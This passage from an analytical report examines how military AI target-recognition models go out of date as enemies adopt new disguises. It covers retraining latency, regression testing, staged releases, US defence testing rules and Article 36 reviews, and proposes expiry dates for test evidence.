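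The drawback is the number of models to maintain. Ukrainian forces use more than 70 different AI and computer-vision systems to strike targets, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. A single new Russian disguise could put many of them out of date at once. A model that uses thermal images can't be retrained or tested on pictures from a daylight camera, so each kind of system needs its own examples and its own test. But retraining one small model can't damage another.

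Responding to an enemy's change with new hardware takes longer. CSIS reports that fitting a Ukrainian recognition kit to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month because engineers have to adjust it by hand.

### How often is the model out of date?

Suppose the enemy makes a sudden change every T weeks, and the army takes L weeks after each change to field an update that fully restores performance. The model is then out of date for L of every T weeks, or all the time if L is at least T.

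Enemies don't change on a fixed schedule. If their changes come at random, once every T weeks on average, the model is up to date only when no change has happened in the last L weeks. The probability of that is e^(−L/T). If the enemy instead changes only in response to a working update, and takes A weeks to do it, each round lasts A + L weeks and the model is out of date for L of them.

| Update latency | Change every 6 weeks | Random changes, 6 weeks apart on average | Change 6 weeks after each update |
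|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 17% | 15% | 14% |
| 2 weeks | 33% | 28% | 25% |
| 4 weeks | 67% | 49% | 40% |
| 6 weeks | 100% | 63% | 50% |
| 12 weeks | 100% | 86% | 67% |

The answer is nearly the same in all three cases when updates are fast. It differs when updates are slow, because random changes are sometimes far apart, and an enemy who waits for an update has no reason to change disguise while the old one still works.

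The disagreement over Project AMMO matters because, if the enemy changes every six weeks, a model that takes five and a half days to update is out of date 13% of the time, while one that takes four weeks is out of date 67% of the time.

An out-of-date model can still be useful. If each change lowers recall from 95% to 77%, a four-week latency gives an average recall of 83%. But this assumes that every update fully restores performance, which is optimistic because the first update after a change has few examples to learn from. If some of the loss remains after each update, the average keeps falling.

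Whether retraining can keep up therefore depends on what the enemy is changing. Zvook's week of data collection is short compared with the two and a half years that Russia's jet-powered drones took to go from first use to mass use. But no reported retraining time is short enough to keep up with changes in paint, since Russia had two striped patterns on its trucks within two days of the first report.

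Testing is the easiest step to drop. If it takes two of the four weeks in an update, an army that skipped it would have an out-of-date model for a third of the time instead of two-thirds. Commanders under attack may well think that worthwhile, and sometimes they will be right. But for the first two weeks of use, nobody would know whether the update had worked or what else it had changed.

### A new model with an old model's score

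A test score applies only to the version of the model that was tested, because retraining a model to recognise striped trucks may make it worse at recognising tanks. Machine-learning researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. The risk is greatest when the new training data contain few examples of the old targets.

An update can do harm if it makes the model even modestly worse at detecting unchanged vehicles. Suppose the old model detects 95% of unchanged vehicles and 50% of a new variant, while the retrained one detects 90% of both. If w is the variant's share of all targets, the old model detects 0.95 − 0.45w of them, so the new model is better only when w is above about 11%. An army that sent the update to every unit would help those that face many of the new vehicles but harm those that face almost none.

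The US Navy's SBIR call for proposals from small businesses, *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, seeks models that could learn in the field from operators' decisions "without affecting prior performance". Such learning would nearly eliminate the delay in retraining. But after a month at sea, every vehicle might carry a slightly different model, none of them the one that evaluators had tested. The models would also learn only from objects that an operator had looked at.

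Evaluators can also overestimate a retrained model by testing it on the examples that prompted the update. Suppose the old model finds 900 of 1,000 vehicles, a recall of 90%, and analysts collect pictures of the 100 it missed. After retraining, the model finds 50 of those 100. But any retrained model makes somewhat different mistakes, so it may also miss 50 vehicles that the old one found, which would leave recall at 90%. The old model scored zero on the 100 pictures because the analysts had picked its failures, so almost any other model would have done better on them.

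The problem is worse if the training and test pictures come from the same batch. Say the army has 300 frames of only 20 striped trucks. A random split puts nearly every truck in both the training and test sets, so the test measures whether the model recognises those 20 trucks again, as with MSTAR's single T-72. The evaluator can instead keep all the frames of four trucks for testing. This removes the overlap, but the test is weak because a model that finds only half of all striped trucks would still find all four one time in 16.

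### Checking the old abilities

To catch forgetting, evaluators can keep a regression set, a fixed collection of labelled examples covering every type of target the model already recognised, and run it after each update. Because both models are tested on the same pictures, the evaluator can count the answers that changed. Suppose the old model finds 190 of 200 tanks. The new one misses 15 of those but finds 5 of the 10 that the old one missed, so recall falls from 95% to 90%. If retraining had not changed how well the model finds tanks, at least 15 of the 20 changed answers would be losses only about 2% of the time, so the drop is probably real.

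That reasoning weakens when the set covers many types. With 20 types and similar numbers for each, about a third of harmless updates would show a loss that large in at least one type. An army that blocked every update after such a result would often delay a good model. It could settle most cases by retesting the affected type on other pictures.

The grid of scores in *Drift Happens* includes such a check, because it also covers held-out examples from every earlier period. Training on everything collected so far, as the researchers did, is the simplest protection against forgetting, but it takes longer with every update. Madaan and colleagues consider it infeasible for large models that need continual updates, so they started each update from the previous model and trained it only on the new data. In a language-modelling task, this predicted later text better than starting each time from the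 same original model. But they tested the models only on later data, so the result doesn't show what the models forgot.

A perfect score on a regression set shows that the model still recognises what it used to recognise, but it is no evidence about targets that appeared after the set was built. Some of the set's answers may also have become wrong. If an army captures BMP-2s and starts using them, a model that correctly stops labelling every BMP-2 as an enemy will lose marks until someone corrects the set.

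The Avengers team keeps a validation set that does not overlap with its training data. In CSIS's example, a model learns to detect a particular Russian tank, and the validation set shows that tank in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind an anti-drone net. This is a much harder test than more pictures like those used in training, and it should reveal many failures before soldiers encounter them, but it can include only disguises that someone has already photographed.

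### Fresh data, released late

Only recent data can show whether the update works on the enemy's current vehicles. In 2022 the Avengers team labelled video from fixed cameras beside main roads and trained models to recognise the Russian equipment driving past. Then Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine, this traffic stopped in most areas, and the models became less useful. The team switched to drone video, which showed vehicles at different angles, sizes and resolutions. A high score on held-out roadside footage would have been a poor guide to how well a model worked on drone video.

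The team's work has grown into Avengers AI Labs, a Defence Ministry platform where outside developers can train models on combat footage. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that it holds more than 5 million labelled frames. In September 2026 Ukraine opened the platform to Britain, which invited up to a dozen companies to submit proposals.

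Ukraine has a good reason to release the data on a delay, which is to protect soldiers who are still fighting, but it means that outside developers test their models on a past battlefield. Livingstone doesn't say how long the delay is. If it is D weeks and the enemy changes every T weeks, then for D/T of the time even the newest available frames are older than the latest change. With a two-week delay and a change every six weeks, that is a third of the time. The delay also adds to the time developers take to respond to a change. In this example, a company that could update its model in two weeks with live data would need four, and its model would be out of date two-thirds of the time instead of one-third.

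The platform's large stock of older frames can't make up for the delay.

In *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, told UNITED24 Media that developers submit their training and validation code to the platform and cannot copy the footage. The arrangement exists for security, but it could also make tests more trustworthy. The ministry could hold back some recent frames and score every company's model on them, as NIST did with the students' handwriting. A company that submitted dozens of versions and kept the best would still gradually fit its model to the hidden frames.

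The same question of age applies to Ukraine's other platform, Brave1 Dataroom. DefenseMirror's *Ukrainian MoD, Palantir Tech Developing Drone Detection Models Using Russian War Data* (2026) describes ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, which developers use to train and validate models. The images cover different weather, times of day and sensors, but the article gives no indication of how recent they are. In an interview with Hunder, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (2026), Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, called the Dataroom "the place where you can understand whether your system works". That holds only for the period the images come from. A collection made mostly before the summer of 2026, for example, would contain few jet-powered Shaheds for training or testing a model meant to recognise them.

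### Releasing the update in stages

An army can avoid the delay by testing on live video. In a staged release, a few units receive the new model first and the rest keep the old one. Ideally, those few units run both models on the same video. Suppose that in one week the new model finds 40 vehicles that the old one missed, and misses 15 that the old one found. The new model has found 25 more vehicles than the old one, however many were there. Analysts only have to check the cases where the models disagree, which is far less work than searching every hour of video.

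This comparison shows which model is better, but not how good either is. The new model's recall is five points higher if 500 vehicles were present, and 2.5 points higher if 1,000 were. The true number is unknown because some vehicles escaped both models. A disguise that defeats both models would not show up in the comparison.

The units in the first stage also see only their own part of the front. If they face infantry on motorcycles, a week of good results is weak evidence of how the model will perform against tanks elsewhere. The enemy may not react to the model until most of the army has it, so even an accurate trial result could fail to hold after full release.

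Staging also takes time. If an update takes two weeks and the trial another two, units outside the trial wait four weeks for the new model. If the enemy adapts every six weeks, their model is out of date two-thirds of the time, the same share as with Ukraine's delayed data. A short trial makes most sense when tests on the regression set have found no serious losses in performance and the army can quickly restore the old model.

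So a retrained model counts as tested only for the targets and conditions in its own tests. The old model's results give evaluators reason to expect similar performance and help them decide where to look for losses, but they don't replace tests of the new model.

### Models that degrade more slowly

An army that can't update its models quickly might prefer one that needs fewer updates. *Drift Happens* compared 21 image models on 37,921 American school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The models had to identify the sex recorded in the yearbook while hairstyles, clothes and picture quality changed over the decades.

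The most accurate models were convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small local patterns. They scored about 93% on the period they had trained up to but averaged 79% on later years, a loss of about 14 points. The researchers also tested large networks that had already learned from huge general collections of images, and trained only a small final layer. These pretrained models lost 8 to 10 points. A small, simple network lost the least, about 7 points, but it fell from 69% to 62%, leaving it far less accurate on later years than the convolutional networks.

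A slow decline is therefore not enough by itself. The researchers advise choosing a model according to how long it will have to last between retrainings. Suppose one model starts at a recall of 93% and loses three points a week, while another starts at 88% and loses one. Averaged over k weeks between retrainings, their recalls are 93 − 1.5k and 88 − 0.5k. The first is better if the army retrains more often than every five weeks, and the second if it retrains less often. If recall must never drop below a set level, the models should be compared on the last day before retraining, when the second has the higher recall if the interval is longer than two and a half weeks.

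Pretrained models fit this need fairly well, and they are quick to update because only the final layer needs training. But they may have been steadier on the portraits partly because the millions of modern images they were trained on probably included hairstyles from the later decades of the test. No collection of images, however, contains a disguise that the enemy hasn't invented yet. Pretrained models also weren't always steadier. In a test on sorting scientific papers by subject, most models of every kind lost about three points, but two of the pretrained ones lost around seven.

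Special training methods have been less promising. Madaan and colleagues, who also tried to predict future models, tested three methods meant to make a model work across different conditions. None consistently beat ordinary training on the data available so far. Slightly shrinking all of a model's internal numbers, to make it less confident, helped with news text but not with portraits or satellite images.

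Neither study had an opponent who wanted the models to fail. The two malware detectors that analyse what an app does are more encouraging, because they held up fairly well against programs written to escape detection. A vehicle recogniser that relied on a truck's shape and movement instead of its colours might also stay accurate for longer, at least until the enemy covered the shape too. Nobody has published a test of this on military vehicles over time, and an army that bought such a model would still need new pictures to check whether it remained accurate.

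## What do military testing rules require when the enemy changes?

US military rules require programmes to watch for changes in the enemy and to plan for retesting, but they mostly let each programme decide which changes call for a retest. None of the main rules sets an expiry date for test results. An army can therefore comply while using a recognition model that evaluators tested only on the vehicles the enemy used last summer.

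### Which models the weapons directive covers

The best-known US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so testers have to consider enemy adaptation from the start.

The directive's strictest review covers only some recognition models. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. If software only flags a truck and a person decides to attack it, the weapon is semi-autonomous and doesn't need this review. A drone sent to attack any truck of a given type would need it, because a type of vehicle doesn't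 count as a target that the operator has selected. The directive doesn't apply at all to unarmed drones, even if the recognition model on board finds targets for artillery.

A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if it differs "substantially" from what the officials approved. The relevant differences include the algorithms, the intended targets and the "expected adversarial countermeasures", but a change in countermeasures counts only if the army has modified the weapon. If the enemy paints its trucks and the army leaves its model alone, the old approval seems to stand, whereas if the army retrains the model on painted trucks, it may need both approvals again. On this reading, updating the model involves more paperwork than keeping the outdated one.

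A programme can reduce this problem by asking at the outset for approval of a weapon that it will retrain regularly against new disguises. Later versions would stay within the approved scope. But the directive doesn't define how big a difference must be to count as substantial, so the programme and the reviewers could disagree. In an urgent case, the officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review.

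The directive also requires the service that owns the weapon to monitor for "changes to the system design or operational environment" that require more testing, even if the weapon hasn't been modified. New enemy vehicles are plausibly part of the operational environment, so an enemy change alone could lead to a retest under this clause. But the clause's stated purpose is to make sure that the weapon keeps resisting interference and avoiding "unintended engagements", which are attacks on things that the commander or operator didn't mean to attack. A model that starts mistaking civilian trucks for tanks clearly raises the risk of unintended engagements. If the model instead overlooks every striped truck, its recall could fall from 95% to 50% without clearly triggering the clause, because missing targets doesn't clearly raise that risk.

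Before the weapon is fielded, the senior officials must also verify that developers can reprogram it "with sufficient rapidity" to correct unintended behaviour. The directive sets no deadline, so an army that takes four weeks to update its weapons and one that takes five days could both meet this requirement.

### The manual for operational testing

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers AI-enabled systems whether or not they are armed, so it applies to the unarmed reconnaissance drone. It focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, as most recognition models do, and excludes generative AI.

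This manual comes closer to making the enemy a reason for retesting. A programme's test strategy must list the measures that evaluators will need to recheck during use because of upgrades and the "rapidly changing threat environment". It must also include a plan for monitoring changes in the system's design or environment. Test organisations must "enable timely detection of data drift", and the programme manager must record "the criteria that will trigger" more operational testing after fielding.

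Much then depends on how the programme manager words the trigger for a retest. "Retest if the threat changes significantly" would arguably satisfy the manual, and so would "retest when 3 of 100 sampled vehicles have armour that the test set lacks". The manager has reason to prefer the vague version, since a retest costs money and may embarrass the programme. Other policies may not help much. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports on a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The GAO found that department-wide policies "do not describe specific processes" for applying leading practices to testing, and that the individual services' policies generally added little. The review covered weapons testing in general, not retest triggers for AI.

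The manual requires evaluators to keep an independent test set hidden from the developers and to include unfamiliar examples in it. The set is also expected to grow over time. Adding examples can hide a problem if evaluators report only one overall score. In the running example, the model found 950 of 1,000 old targets but finds only half of the vehicles of a new variant. If evaluators add 100 pictures of the variant, the model finds 1,000 of 1,100 targets, or 91%, and still meets its 90% requirement. But by week six the variant makes up 40% of the enemy's vehicles, so recall in the field is 77%.

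The manual suggests a remedy, measuring how closely the test data match the actual operational environment, but only as an example of a criterion that testers might adopt. It also bases the independent set on existing scenarios, such as those defence planners use, and these can be out of date too.

### Who has to notice?

The directive requires the service that owns the weapon to notice the change, while the manual assigns the job to the programme manager and the test organisations. The first person to see a new disguise will often be a drone operator or an intelligence analyst. Neither document gives that person a specific duty to tell the testers, so a report of the disguise could easily stop at the unit's own headquarters.

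DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, sets standards for collecting data after fielding and decides what follow-up testing autonomous weapons need. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that would leave it with about half its staff. The rules did not change, but the office had fewer people to question a programme's vague triggers for follow-up testing. Three months later the department also moved its Chief Digital and AI Officer, whose duties include guidance on testing AI in weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) notes that this official now reports to the head of research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. According to the memo ordering the move, the purpose was to adopt AI faster.

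The directive also requires commanders to use these weapons in a manner consistent with their testing. A cautious commander might read that as ruling out the use of a model against vehicles that weren't in its test. To follow that reading, the commander would need to know which vehicles the test included.

Programmes may not follow the rules closely either. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October 2026 GAO report on Pentagon AI projects, including some for target recognition and for seeing through camouflage. Officials said the projects didn't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines.

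### Legal reviews of weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Britain and Ukraine have ratified the protocol. The United States hasn't, but its Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews, including when weapons are modified.

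Article 36 requires a review of new weapons, so it doesn't require one when an enemy repaints its equipment. Retraining the weapon's AI might trigger a review, but the article doesn't define "new" or say when a review must be repeated.

This can matter because a legal reviewer may rely on test results to judge whether a weapon can tell military from civilian objects. In the earlier example of label shift, the share of tank alarms that were false rose from about 5% to slightly more than half when trucks largely replaced tanks. If those trucks were civilian, a legal review based on the 5% figure would be badly out of date, even though neither the weapon nor the law had changed. Article 57 of the same treaty partly fills this gap. For every attack, it requires the people who plan or decide on it to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. A commander who knew that the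 5% figure was old would have good reason to check each alarm more carefully.

| Rule | Does a change to the system trigger a retest or review? | Does a change in the enemy? | Expiry date | Who must notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Yes, if substantial | Only if the weapon also changes | None | The service that owns the weapon |
| Directive 3000.09, monitoring | Yes, if needed for confidence in safety | Yes, on the same condition | None | The service that owns the weapon |
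| Manual 5000.101 | Yes | Yes, under criteria that the programme manager writes | None | Programme manager and test organisations |
| Article 36 | Yes, if the result is a new weapon | No | None | The state |

### A directive under revision

The US rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no updated directive appears to be public.

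A yearly review of the directive doesn't require a yearly test of any weapon. The memorandum's stated reason for the review is the rapid progress of AI, not changes in enemy forces. A separate order, which may matter more for retesting, gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI systems, including those already in use. Some of these methods may be classified.

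The White House also wants contracts or other measures to ensure no company can "materially modify" a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a supplier from quietly replacing a tested model with an untested one. But it could add an approval step each time a supplier retrains its model to recognize a new enemy disguise.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new directive "compresses" testing (Gallego (2026)). The pressure for speed has continued. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports on a November memo meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approvals for counter-drone weapons. Drones are among the fastest-changing targets, so slow approvals and reliance on old tests are both especially risky for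 these weapons.

### "Not executable"

One way to deal with a changing enemy is to keep testing systems after they are fielded, as the National Academies committee wanted. DOT&E sponsored research on the problem, including the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), which covers "continuously evolving systems". But Beyrodt, a US test design director, stated in the presentation *Test Design Policies and Practices* (2023) that continuous operational testing of a system with AI "is not executable".

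Beyrodt's slide doesn't explain the difficulty, but an operational test needs users, somebody to play the enemy, and time on a test range. If each test took three weeks and a new version of the model arrived every two, one team could test at most 17 of the 26 versions delivered in a year, and a newer version would be available by the time it finished each test.

Beyrodt proposes testing the system on delivery and including AI regression tests in later rounds of operational testing. That would help catch forgetting, but it wouldn't reveal a new enemy disguise.

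The disagreement is smaller if "continuous testing" means scoring the model on newly labelled pictures rather than running field exercises without a break. A computer can do the scoring overnight, and testers are already supposed to automate as much as possible under the operational testing manual. People still have to find and label the pictures, but that takes far less work than an exercise.

Testing a model on pictures doesn't show how people will use the system, however. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* describes how the US research agency DARPA moved an AI dogfighting program from a simulator to a real aircraft. The program had easily beaten a human pilot in simulation, but in the air, many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited its developers led the safety pilots to switch it off. Similarly, a retrained recognition model might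 find more tanks in a set of pictures but raise so many alarms that tired operators start to ignore it. Armies still need operational tests to find such problems, even if they can't run them for every update.

### Giving a test result an expiry date

The lack of an expiry date for test results is a problem in civilian AI too. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) surveyed 262 papers on validating AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and found only 14 that were mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time. They describe systems that still appear to comply because their test evidence remains "formally on file" after conditions have changed. Monitoring may show that the data have drifted, but in their view no rule establishes when that drift requires a new test.

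Several proposals from 2026 are meant to supply this link. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) follows aviation in proposing that every AI governance document list the events that end its validity, set a maximum interval between checks and name who must start the next check. Under the aviation standard DO-330, old evidence lapses after certain changes unless the applicant shows that it still holds, whereas evidence about AI normally stands until somebody objects.

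*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) makes the check automatic. A passing result from a test at time t₀ is valid at time t only if

t ≤ t₀ + τ,

where τ is a maximum age, and if the digital fingerprints of everything that the test depended on still match. A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and in practice any alteration to the file changes it. This works well for the model, its settings and the test data. Nobody can calculate a fingerprint of the enemy's trucks, so the only automatic protection against a change in them is the age limit.

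The interval τ is difficult to choose. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues that it should depend on how fast the relevant kind of evidence has been going out of date, rather than on a fixed schedule. That makes sense when pictures of truck chassis stay useful longer than recordings of drone radios. But a rate measured in a quiet period can underestimate how fast evidence will go out of date, as it would have just before Russia's jet-powered drones spread.

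*R-BED* (2026) gives the most detailed scheme. It proposes a register that records, for each claim, the test behind it, the exact system and conditions tested, the date, an owner, a date for review and, if wanted, a firm expiry date. Claims with serious consequences must also have a list of events that invalidate them. What happens after a change depends on its size and on how much the evidence relies on the part that changed:

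| Size of the change | Evidence relies critically on the part | Part is relevant | Part is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | A person checks that the evidence still holds | Only record the change | Only record the change |
| Minor change | Repeat the test | A person checks the evidence | Only record the change |
| Major change | Treat the evidence as invalid | Repeat the test | A person checks the evidence |

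*R-BED* lists only parts of the system, such as the model, its data and its tools. To use the scheme for target recognition, an evaluator would have to add the enemy's vehicles to the list of things the evidence critically relies on.

### An expiry record for a recognition model

Here is how such a record might look for the model in the running example. The numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
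|---|---|
| Claim | Version 7 finds at least 90% of enemy vehicles in daylight drone video from the southern sector |
| Evidence | It found 950 of 1,000 vehicles in video recorded on 1–14 June |
| Monitoring signal | Each week, analysts sort 100 vehicles from randomly chosen video by type and disguise |
| Review if | One of the 100 is of a kind that the test set lacks |
| Claim is void if | Three or more of the 100 are of such a kind, or the army changes the model or the camera |
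| Review by | 12 July |
| Expires on | 9 August |
| Owner | A named officer in the test unit, outside the programme office |

The threshold of three follows from the requirement of 90% recall. The model scored 95%, so if it misses every new vehicle, recall drops below 90% once they exceed 5.3% of the total (0.05/0.95). At that share, a random sample of 100 vehicles will include three or more of the new kind about 90% of the time. If the new kind makes up only 1%, the threshold will void the claim needlessly about 8% of the time. A threshold of one would do so 63% of the time, so a single sighting leads only to a review.

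In the running example, the new variant averages 3.3% of the enemy's vehicles in the first week and 10% in the second. The first week's sample would void the claim about two times in three, and the second week's almost certainly would. The claim stops being true on day 12, so the warning would come five days early or two days late, before adding the time analysts need to sort the pictures.

The expiry date alone would be nearly useless here, because recall falls to 77% within six weeks. It is a backup in case the monitoring fails, for example because a disguise fools both the analysts and the model.

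A void claim doesn't always require a full new test:

| Event | What the army needs to do |
|---|---|
| Some vehicles get new armour | Test the model on vehicles with that armour, then recalculate overall recall |
| Tanks give way to trucks | Recalculate from the recall for each type, with no new pictures if those figures are still valid |
| Captured vehicles change sides | Correct the labels for allegiance and score the model again |
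| Thermal cameras replace daylight ones | Run a complete new test |
| The army retrains the model | Run the regression set and test on recent pictures |

The army also has to decide what happens to the model in the meantime. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* describes a gate that blocks software from release if it lacks valid evidence. This is reasonable before release but would be a poor rule in combat, where a model that finds 77% of vehicles may be much better than none. If the army automatically stopped using the model whenever a claim became void, the enemy could take it out of use by repainting a few trucks. It would be more sensible to tell commanders that the 90% figure no longer holds and let them decide whether to keep using the model, perhaps with an extra human check on each alarm.

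### Fast and thin, or thorough and late?

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, argues for much faster testing. He told an audience at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, that updates may come "in hours and days, not months and years", and that without them a model will "go stale" and could end up worse than no AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine also reports his suggestion that specially qualified people in each unit could test updates during a war, instead of sending every update back to a central facility.

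Shanahan nevertheless warned against rushing to field systems out of fear of losing to China, because some would not work and the enemy would try to counter them. Josh Wallin, who wrote the CNAS report launched at the event, worried that the Pentagon could instead get "bogged down in process" by treating an office program like a weapon. His report recommends adapting test safety rules for uncrewed systems, since a failed test puts fewer lives at risk (CNAS (2025)).

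When the enemy is changing, a small recent test soon gives a better estimate of recall than a large old one. In the running example, recall falls by three points a week. A new test on 50 vehicles has a typical random error of about four points. The test on 1,000 vehicles has almost no random error, but after about ten days its result is just as far off because recall has fallen since the test, and the error keeps growing.

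A small test is much weaker evidence about rare and serious mistakes. Suppose an army wants to be 95% sure that its model mistakes fewer than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles for military ones. It would need to test the model on about 3,000 independent pictures of civilian vehicles and get no false alarms. If it tested only 50 pictures and got no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. The difficulty of ruling out rare mistakes is the best argument for thorough testing, and it applies even when the enemy changes every week.

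An army can get part of both benefits because the two kinds of evidence go out of date at different speeds. Civilian drivers aren't trying to fool the model, so a large collection of pictures of civilian vehicles should stay useful much longer than pictures of enemy ones. The army can build this collection once, add to it occasionally and automatically run every new version of the model on it. It can then put most of its labelling effort into small weekly samples of the enemy's current vehicles.

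Approving the procedure in advance would save more time. Mirto and colleagues point to US guidance for medical devices on "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer sets out beforehand which changes it intends to make and how it will test them. A weapons programme could similarly ask for approval to retrain its model on new disguises, provided that each version passes the regression set and a test on recent pictures. Updates within the plan wouldn't need another senior review, but the programme would still need one if the enemy changed in a way the plan didn't cover, such as by moving from vehicles to small ground robots.

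An enemy can go through a whole round of adaptation while an army waits for slow approval. The Ukrainian drone-repair workshop waited nine months for certification. A recognition model that waited as long could have missed the entire period in 2026 when Russia's jet-powered drones went from rare to common.
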